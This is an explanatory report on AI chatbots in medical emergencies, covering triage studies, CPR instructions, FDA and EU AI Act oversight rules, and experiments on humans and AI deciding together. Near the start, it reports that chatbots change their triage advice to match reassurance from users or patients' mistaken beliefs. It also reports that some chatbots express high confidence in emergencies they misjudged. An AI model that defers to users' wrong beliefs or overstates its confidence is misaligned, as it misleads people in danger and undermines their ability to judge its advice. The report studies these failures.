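The odds ratio of 11.7 is less alarming than it sounds, because only about three of these 480 responses fell below the range doctors judged acceptable. The reassurance mostly moved the advice between two defensible answers. In urgent cases with one right answer, the reassurance made no significant difference.

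The shift still makes the chatbot less useful as a second opinion for someone whose partner has said "it's probably nothing", because that remark may have influenced the answer.

A patient's own mistaken belief can have a larger effect. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026), simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis while talking to six older models. GPT-4o's accuracy on exam questions fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5's from 64.0% to 25.0%. The simulated patients held their beliefs unusually firmly, but it still seems wise to describe the symptoms to a chatbot before mentioning any suspected diagnosis.

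### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". The tool is meant for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics. The researchers instructed it to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more.

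In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer also objected to the forced choice, and another thought that people with a true emergency would be more likely to call 911. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some people would ask the chatbot anyway, since it is available at all hours and can be used in an emergency. They also argued that ordinary users would give less complete information than clinicians, so performance in real use was unlikely to be better. That is plausible, but a chatbot might get some of the missing information by asking questions.

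Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 cases to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. They varied whether the case kept its original wording or was worded as a patient might put it, and whether the model had to choose a letter or could answer freely. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four original emergency cases.

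| Wording of the case | Model chose a letter | Model answered freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Like a patient's | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The 50% is less worrying than it looks, because the grading scale had no level for "today". For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical free answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The two AI models grading the answers often recorded this as "within 24–48 hours", although a patient who followed the advice would be much safer than one who waited two days.

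With the original wording, and when they had to choose a letter, the six models made eight errors in 48 responses, all on the asthma case without test results. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers did not think this patient clearly needed the emergency department. When the asthma case included the test results and the models had to choose a letter, they always got it right. This suggests that other models can avoid the 13 errors ChatGPT Health made on that case.

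Newer models may do better still. OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluation, physicians found fewer missed warning signs in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, than in answers other physicians wrote with unlimited time. The evaluation did not measure what patients did after reading the answers.

A chatbot may express high confidence even when it is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged. They also gave high ratings 95.6% of the time overall, so the ratings were little help in identifying mistakes.

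### Good answers that people did not get

About 60% of the free answers in the retest depended on something the patient still had to check or report. Such advice works only if the patient and the chatbot interpret each other's messages correctly. An Oxford-led team tested whether they do.

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed conditions that might be causing them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses for each group.

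When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition.

Some of the loss occurred before the model answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Further loss occurred after the model answered. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but fewer than half of those conversations can have led to a final answer that included one. The models typically suggested about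 two conditions, and only a third of the suggestions were relevant. The conditions participants chose from them were not much more likely to be relevant.

Two participants asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second participant had left out a vital detail, but GPT-4o also failed to warn that a severe headache with a stiff neck can be dangerous however it starts. A nurse on the phone would probably have asked how the headache began.

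In another conversation, the model recommended calling a partial US phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number, neither of which would have helped someone in Britain.

These models are now old, and the participants were not in pain or afraid. Someone who is actually ill may describe their symptoms more fully, or may be too frightened to describe them well. But better models will not necessarily solve the problem, since these models already had much more medical knowledge than they conveyed. Tests with simulated patients would not have revealed this problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI models acting as patients, the results were better and only weakly reflected how real people had done.

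Symptom checkers may do better because they usually take users through a series of questions, so users don't need to know that a sudden start to symptoms matters. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, reports that Cotte and colleagues found an AI symptom checker reduced people's uncertainty and led them to use health care more appropriately.

The evidence so far supports giving more weight to a chatbot's advice to go to hospital than to its advice to wait. Going is usually sensible, because people in the Oxford study tended to underestimate how serious their condition was. Advice to wait should not stop someone who was already planning to call for help.

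### Instructions for CPR

Early tests of automated CPR instructions went badly. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* describes research from 2023 in which only 28% of the assistants' answers suggested calling the emergency services. About a third gave CPR instructions, but only 12% gave them aloud, although someone with both hands on a patient's chest needs to hear them. *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* includes chatbot advice to use a defibrillator that did not say to start CPR.

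Recent chatbots do much better. In 2026, a team led from the University of California, San Diego, compared chatbots' CPR instructions with those dispatchers gave in 12 real 911 calls, then built a specialised system, ChatCPR. TrendWatching gives the average share of guideline steps that each covered.

| Source of instructions | Basic steps | Advanced steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 85% | 63% |
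| General chatbots | 90% | 70% |
| ChatCPR | 100% | 99% |

General chatbots scored from 79% (Gemini) to 97% (Grok and Claude) on the basic steps of CPR, such as where and how fast to press, according to Labcompare's *AI Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in CPR Coaching for Bystanders*. These scores don't cover advanced steps, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions.

These scores measure the instructions, not whether a frightened bystander would press harder or start sooner after hearing them. A complete set of instructions may take longer to follow. In a randomised simulation with untrained university students, *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* found that a simpler script helped people recognise an arrest and start compressions sooner without reducing overall CPR quality. A dispatcher who leaves out an advanced step may therefore save useful time. Twelve calls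 are too few to represent dispatchers in general.

Dispatchers send help as well as giving instructions. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a 2026 review, describes an older test in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot played the dispatcher. When the bystander was unsure whether the patient was breathing, the chatbot failed to ask for the address in five of ten runs. With a real patient, asking could have been just as dangerous, because someone who has given an address may believe that help is coming, and a chatbot with no link to the ambulance service can't send it.

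Resuscitation specialists involved in this research recommend AI as an addition to existing help. The Safar Center, a research institute whose staff worked on ChatCPR, describes the system in *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* as support for responders, not a replacement for them. Malik's *How AI is Simplifying CPR Education* summarises a 2025 paper in *Resuscitation* that recommended combining AI tools with hands-on training.

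### One collapse, minute by minute

Suppose a man collapses in his kitchen and only his adult daughter is there. *The Doctor Will See You Now* reports that in the United States, almost three minutes pass between a 911 call and a bystander's first compressions. The table uses three minutes for an untrained caller. It also assumes that the dispatcher sends an ambulance 45 seconds into the call and that the crew take eight minutes to arrive.

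| Event | Untrained, calls at once | Untrained, asks a chatbot first | Trained, calls at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| She calls the emergency number | 0:15 | 1:00 | 0:15 |
| An ambulance sets out | 1:00 | 1:45 | 1:00 |
| She starts compressions | 3:15 | 4:00 | 0:30 |
| The crew arrive | 9:00 | 9:45 | 9:00 |

Even if the chatbot correctly tells the daughter to call emergency services, asking it first delays everything else by 45 seconds. Its instructions might get her to start compressions sooner, but no help would be on the way until she called. She should therefore call first and put the phone on speaker.

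After that, a chatbot could help if the call is in a queue, or if the dispatcher doesn't speak her language or gives no CPR instructions. A second person could ask it where to find the nearest defibrillator, though its answer might be wrong. Once a dispatcher is giving instructions, the chatbot is more likely to get in the way. The Überlingen crew's dilemma showed that people need to know beforehand which instructions take priority. In a medical emergency, the dispatcher's instructions should, because the dispatcher can respond to what is happening and knows where the ambulance is.

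### What first-aid training adds

In the table, training saves far more time than a chatbot could. The trained daughter starts compressions two minutes and 45 seconds earlier than the untrained one who calls at once. At 110 a minute, she gives her father about 300 more before the ambulance arrives.

A trained bystander can start CPR early because she recognises cardiac arrest. People in cardiac arrest often gasp, and an untrained person may mistake this for breathing and tell a chatbot or dispatcher that the person is breathing. Someone who has learned about gasping can give more accurate information.

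Training also teaches people to start CPR before they are certain it is needed. If failing to give CPR to someone in cardiac arrest is 50 times as bad as giving it to someone who doesn't need it, the threshold rule justifies starting once the chance of an arrest exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The chance is well above that when a person is unresponsive and not breathing normally, so asking a chatbot first wouldn't justify the delay.

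*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* describes interviews which found that fear of death, legal trouble and catching a disease made people less willing to give CPR. A calm voice from a dispatcher or chatbot might ease some of these fears. Only 2% of Americans hold a CPR certificate, according to UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, so most bystanders will need instructions.

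A trained person is also more likely to notice a bad instruction, such as the advice to use a defibrillator with no mention of compressions, because they can compare it with the steps they learned. But training probably helps only with what the course covered. Even physicians accepted false labels about an invented disease, so someone who has practised CPR on a dummy may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a wheezing child can wait until morning.

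### When no help can come

A phone that can reach an online chatbot can often make an emergency call too, so people rarely have to rely on a chatbot alone. According to DHInsights, OpenAI has reported more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes from a hospital, but most of the senders can presumably still call someone. Exceptions include regions without an ambulance service, disasters in which nobody answers emergency calls, and journeys to places rescuers cannot reach.

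In those places, a bystander without a chatbot may have to guess. If so, a general chatbot that covers 90% of the basic steps of CPR is clearly worth using. ChatCPR is open source, so developers could try to build a version that works offline. However, CPR mainly keeps a patient alive until a defibrillator or further treatment is available. If neither is coming, a chatbot may do more good in emergencies that a bystander can resolve, such as choking or heavy bleeding.

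Good advice also depends on how far the patient is from a hospital. In the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, one model's advice to the asthma patient was to go to the emergency department if the tightness returned within four hours. That could be reasonable for someone who lives ten minutes from a hospital, but a patient on an island four hours away by boat may have to leave before the tightness returns. Users should state the journey time in their first message, because the chatbot can't allow for it otherwise.

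When no professional is available to correct a chatbot's mistakes, people should be quicker to follow advice that would do little harm if it were wrong, such as pressing hard on a bleeding wound. Moving someone who has fallen, or giving them another person's medicine, could make things much worse. A chatbot's recommendation alone is a poor reason to do either unless leaving them where they are or withholding the medicine is clearly more dangerous.

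## Rules on who must be able to check the advice

A lone bystander who follows a chatbot's advice has nobody to check it. Professionals who use decision support are supposed to check the advice themselves, and both US and EU rules rely on their ability to do so. In the United States, some medical software is exempt from regulation if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, emergency software will have to meet extra requirements even if a person makes every decision, and that person must be able to overrule the software.

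### The US test for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and may require the developer to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device. Software qualifies for this exclusion only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
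2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or offers them recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion largely decides who checks the advice. The law leaves the checking to professionals if they can examine the reasons for a recommendation. Otherwise, hospitals can still use the software, but its developer has to meet the FDA's rules for medical devices.

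A general statement that the software is accurate isn't enough. The FDA gives the example of a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Doctors have plenty of time to consider its suggestions, but it still counts as a medical device because they can't see which facts about the patient influenced those suggestions.

### How the FDA treats urgent decisions

The September 2022 version of the FDA's guidance on how it interprets the test, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, treated software for time-critical decisions as failing both the third and fourth criteria. One reason the FDA gave was automation bias. People are more likely to accept software's advice uncritically when it gives a single answer than when it gives a list, and in an emergency they have too little time to consider other information. The FDA therefore regarded an urgent alarm as directing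 a professional's judgement rather than supporting it.

The regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson objected that Congress had put no such limit in the law, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. His objection is persuasive for the third criterion, which covers recommendations to professionals and does not mention urgency. It is weaker for the fourth, because reviewing a recommendation independently takes time.

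The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered unusual for changes of this size. According to the National Law Review, that version removed most of the language about urgency from the third criterion but left it in at least one place. On 29 January, the FDA issued a replacement, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose list of requirements for the third criterion no longer mentions urgency.

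| Issue | September 2022 | 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency and the third criterion | Software for urgent decisions fails | Urgency is no longer a separate reason to fail |
| Urgency and the fourth criterion | Software fails because there is too little time for review | Unchanged |
| One recommendation instead of several | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
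| Automation bias | More likely with a single answer or an urgent decision | Still more likely with an urgent decision, but the warning about single answers is gone |
| Alarms for life-threatening conditions | Devices | Devices |

Software must meet every criterion, so for emergencies the revision changed the FDA's reasoning more than the result. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental shift towards deregulation.

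The main change concerns advice that is not urgent. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for some software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but it will enforce them if the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The agency similarly distinguishes advice on chronic back pain from advice on back pain after an injury.

The distinction is sensible, but people who have time to check advice may still check it poorly. The Lahore physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The fourth criterion concerns whether the software is meant to allow a proper review. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether their design achieves this. A stricter test would be to plant errors in the software's recommendations and count how many the intended users catch.

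The test also depends on the intended use. A program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and test results might not be regulated if its developer intends it for an ordinary clinic, but would be if it were intended for a resuscitation team. A doctor could still use the clinic version in a resuscitation room, though.

### Emergency software under EU law

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including evaluating or classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities, and triaging emergency patients. The Act allows high-risk systems but places duties on their developers ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers").

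The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, state that a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". One example in the guidelines closely resembles the Copenhagen system.

| What the system does | Classification in the draft |
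|---|---|
| Listens to an emergency call and helps the call-taker judge how serious it is | High-risk |
| Identifies life-threatening calls in a queue and alerts a call-taker | High-risk |
| Prioritises patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Forecasts disasters without any link to dispatch | Not high-risk |
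| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Exempt, because it only organises facts |

For the warehouse monitor, the draft usually puts the boundary between informing and recommending. US law leaves some recommendations unregulated if a professional can check them.

Informing people can influence them too. A transcript that highlights "chest pain" but not "I can't wake him" might lead a call-taker to overlook the more urgent fact. Similarly, radiologists spent less time looking at images in which the AI had failed to mark a cancer. An emergency service should therefore test a keyword tool for omissions even if the law doesn't class it as high-risk.

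### When the EU duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for emergency calls and the other listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. The new start dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because the Act lists their use.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product-safety law, which can include triage software that counts as a medical device.

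A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public emergency call centre could therefore use existing software for more than three years before having to comply.

The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff about AI. Organisations had to ensure that staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now they only have to take measures to support AI literacy. This may matter less in emergencies than it seems, because nobody has shown that a general AI course protects doctors from wrong advice. The separate duty to assign competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems is more important.

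### What an overseer must be able to do

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, they must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
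- interpret the system's output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Under *Article 26*, in the same European Commission edition, deployers must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them, which Seattle did not do for its 911 callers.

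Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 may be the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for making the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias when the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. They also fear that providers will only print a warning. That would probably achieve little, since printing "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference in Skitka's experiment. A provider could do more by supplying simulated cases in which the system fails.

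Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that reduce automation bias, but recognise that this would be hard to enforce. One wrong decision does not prove bias, so a court would probably need experts to examine how staff used the system, including how quickly they accepted its advice. In some fields, such as hiring, people may not agree on which decision was right.

Emergency services can often find out later whether a patient was in cardiac arrest. By comparing those outcomes with the system's logs, a service could measure how often its staff accept wrong advice and how often they reject good advice.

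### When a right to override helps

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert named Walter warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Overseers need time to act, information about the case and enough skill to recognise a mistake. They also have to avoid overruling the system when it is right.

Let e be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong. Suppose the overseer corrects a share c of the wrong ones, but replaces a share w of the right ones with a wrong decision. Overriding improves accuracy only if

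ec > (1 − e)w, or c/w > (1 − e)/e.

In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so the ratio c/w had to exceed about 2.3. It was about 2.6 for the very experienced radiologists but only about 1 for the inexperienced ones.

If a system is wrong only 5% of the time, c/w has to exceed 19. So the more accurate a system is, the harder it is to override it usefully. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a related problem, which is that people trust accurate systems more and so become less likely to notice when they fail.

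This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In an emergency, wrongly withholding help is often much worse than sending it unnecessarily. A service could therefore let any dispatcher override the software to send more help, but require a quick second check before a dispatcher overrides it to send less. The AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric identifications, but it has no such rule for emergency calls, where waiting for a second person could be dangerous.

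### Stopping the system and assigning responsibility

Even when overseers can't correct individual decisions, they can sometimes stop a system that keeps failing. A dispatcher may have seconds to judge one call, but a manager can review a month of calls and suspend the software if it has missed several emergencies. This is a strong reason to keep people in charge, provided that someone collects the outcomes. The service also needs staff who can do the work without the software, or switching it off could cause harm.

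Oversight also makes someone responsible for the decision, which may encourage care. But the FDA's test and Article 14 don't settle whether a doctor is liable for harming a patient by following wrong advice or rejecting good advice. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a professional acted with reasonable care in the circumstances. A doctor could be asked why they followed the software without checking it, or why they ignored its warning. Some clinicians in the resuscitation experiment feared the consequences of overruling the AI.

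Pilots have clearer instructions because they know in advance that an international rule requires them to follow collision advisories. A hospital could specify which alerts staff must follow and which they may reject, though its policy wouldn't bind a court. The hospital could also record how much time and information staff had.

It would be unfair to put all the responsibility on a nurse who had ten seconds and no explanation of the advice. The developer controls the system's accuracy and how it presents its advice, while the hospital controls staffing and training. Each should answer for what it could have changed. The AI Act allows authorities to fine providers and deployers who neglect their duties, but a fine doesn't compensate the patient.

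### Staged delegation in Utah

Utah is testing whether physicians can check fewer of an AI's decisions over time. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. Physicians check every renewal at first and only a sample later, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

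| Stage | Physician's role in Utah | Possible equivalent for emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 renewals in each class of drug | Reviews and verifies every renewal | The software makes recommendations in the background while dispatchers decide without seeing them |
| Later renewals | Reviews a random sample of about 10% | The software handles one narrow type of call, and a person checks a sample, plus every call followed by a serious outcome |

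Not everyone approves of the state's methods. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls them "a flawed regulatory playbook".

The narrow scope and gradual expansion would suit emergencies, but approval in advance would often take too long. Running the software in the background avoids that delay and keeps the AI's answer from influencing the person, as it could influence a physician who sees a proposed renewal before forming an opinion. Before reviewing only a sample of calls, the service could add a stage in which the software handles its calls and a person reviews each one within minutes.

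A first stage of 250 cases would be far too short for emergencies. If the AI made no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, its true rate of such mistakes would probably be below 1.2%. But if 1% of emergency calls concern cardiac arrests, 250 calls include only two or three. Software that recognised all three might still miss up to 63% of arrests. It would have to recognise 59 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, and that would take about 5,900 calls. An emergency service should therefore count emergencies rather than calls when deciding when to move to the next stage.

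Random checks can also overlook rare failures. If software wrongly treated two emergencies in 1,000 calls as routine, a random 10% sample would include neither about 81% of the time. Reviewers therefore need to look for callers who later went to hospital or died. If they find too many missed emergencies, the service should return to the previous stage.

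## What pooled experiments show about people and AI deciding together

On average, experiments have found that a person and an AI system don't decide better together than the better of the two would alone. This weakens the case for laws that keep a person in charge of an AI system's advice.

### Better than the person, worse than the best

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

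g = (M₁ − M₂)/s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of two groups and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Both results can hold because people using AI often score somewhere between people alone and the AI alone. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. The advice helped them a lot, but they would have scored higher by always following it. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and people using the AI scored 90%.

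| Type of experiment | Together, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would fit the mammography experiment, where very experienced radiologists corrected many more of the AI's wrong suggestions than less experienced ones did. Emergency decisions are mostly choices between set options, such as whether to send an ambulance, so the less favourable results are the relevant ones.

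The comparison with the better party is demanding, though. Researchers learn which party was better only after the experiment, whereas a hospital has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. The higher of two measured scores is also partly luck. If the law or the public won't accept a machine acting alone, the gain over the unaided person matters more.

The latest evidence doesn't support the idea that people are finding newer AI systems easier to work with. That was one possible reason why, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people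 with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments).

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Small experiments also reported larger gains over people working alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

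### When two judgements are better than one

Suppose a dispatcher and a program each classify 100 calls as urgent or not. The dispatcher is right about 80 and the program about 85. If the dispatcher also gets all 15 of the program's mistakes wrong, the two can't do better than 85 by choosing between their answers. If their errors are independent, the calls divide like this:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
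|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher right | 68 | 12 |
| Dispatcher wrong | 17 | 3 |

They disagree on 29 calls. A dispatcher who always knew which of them to believe would get 97 calls right, but one who chose by tossing a coin would average 82.5, fewer than the program alone.

Let x be the number of cases that only the person gets right, y the number that only the program gets right, and s the share of disagreements that the person settles correctly. If the person never changes an answer on which both agree, the combination beats both parties only when

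s > max(x, y)/(x + y).

Here the dispatcher has to settle more than 17 of the 29 disagreements correctly, or about 59%. If the program's accuracy rose to 98%, the dispatcher would have to settle more than about 92% of disagreements correctly.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves an equivalent condition and examines seven sets of clinical decisions. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Most of the AI systems were simulated. The last two columns are calculated from the researchers' counts.

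| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Disagreements settled correctly | Share needed for a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 55% | 68% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 52% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% | 68% |
| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 56% | 57% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 58% | 55% |
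| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 69% | 58% |

Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven, and in all three the clinicians were already at least slightly better than the AI. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, was measured in only seven orthopaedic specialists.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their counts, clinicians in those four studies lost far more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Clinicians who were initially wrong rejected correct advice in 1,339 of 2,016 cases (66%), while those who were initially right accepted wrong advice in 169 of 1,188 (14%). *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also found that people heavily underused a fairly accurate aid, combining its judgements with their own much less efficiently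 than pairs of people combined theirs.

Newer models make fewer errors that people can correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, on subjects from science to detecting deception. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing between their answers based on how confident each was raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants were not specialists, and an emergency doctor would probably catch more errors in an emergency case.

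### When an alert is worse than none

An alert can also do harm by taking attention away from other work. Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find how reliable an alert has to be before it helps. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) explains that Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better or worse with the automation than without it. A line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Reliability here means the share of all cases, emergencies or not, that the system classifies correctly.

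People could avoid the harm by ignoring a poor alert, but they often don't. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, they may keep relying on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even when they would do better without it.

The 70% figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis using the size of each effect and put the crossing point at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. All the harmful effects in their data came from two studies by one research group, and without them there would have been no crossing point.

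Overall reliability is also a poor measure when emergencies are rare. The Copenhagen model classified about 97% of calls correctly, far above either threshold, yet fewer than a fifth of its alerts were real. Software that never raised an alert would have classified about 99.3% of those calls correctly. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It passed their 65% threshold if they counted every time it correctly gave no alert, but failed if they counted none of those times. They also looked for a similar threshold for positive predictive value, but the data were too inconsistent to give one.

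A language model's reliability also varies from one kind of emergency to another. ChatGPT Health recognised a stroke every time but missed most of the asthma emergencies, so an average over both would be little use to someone with asthma. The pooled studies covered only tasks in which people had all the information the automation had, so they can't show how reliable a system such as TCAS, which has information the crew lack, has to be.

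Some evidence suggests that people do better with an alert that misses more but gives fewer false alarms. One simulated-flight experiment in the pooled data compared two aids that were each right 60% of the time. The aid prone to false alarms worsened performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures, while the aid prone to misses made no significant difference to either. But another experiment by the same group, on simulated drone flights, found no consistent advantage for either kind.

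Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where participants looked. False alarms made participants slower to check the system after an alert, and misses drew their attention away from a separate surveillance task. A dispatcher whose alert rarely sounds may therefore respond to it faster, but has to listen more closely for what it misses.

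### More automation and worse failures

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of a system. They measured how the degree of automation related to performance using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of another, to 1, when the two match. Routine performance improved as automation increased (τ = 0.51). But when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves, they did worse the more it had been doing for them (τ = −0.34).

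The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing a situation to choosing an action. In the warehouse, this would mean going from showing the temperature under the floor to telling the crew to leave. In the six studies that included this step, τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure seems to rest on only two of them. Onnasch and colleagues advised keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over.

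Rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a hospital can't use the analysis to judge whether better routine care outweighs worse failures. That depends on how often the system fails and how much harm follows. Most participants were students, and none had practised with a failing system beforehand. Such practice helped in the experiments by Bahner and colleagues.

The breakdowns were also unlike most failures of a language model. When an autopilot disconnects, the crew know they have to fly, but a chatbot that misses a diagnosis usually answers as fluently as ever, so nobody realises they need to take over. A single reply may also report the facts, interpret them and recommend a treatment, which makes it hard for a hospital to automate the analysis but leave the choice of treatment to staff.

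### Who should give an opinion first

Making people decide before they see the advice is a popular way to reduce overreliance, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that it works. It may protect people from bad advice partly by making them less open to any advice. Clinicians decided first in all seven of the studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, and in five of those studies they then rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them.

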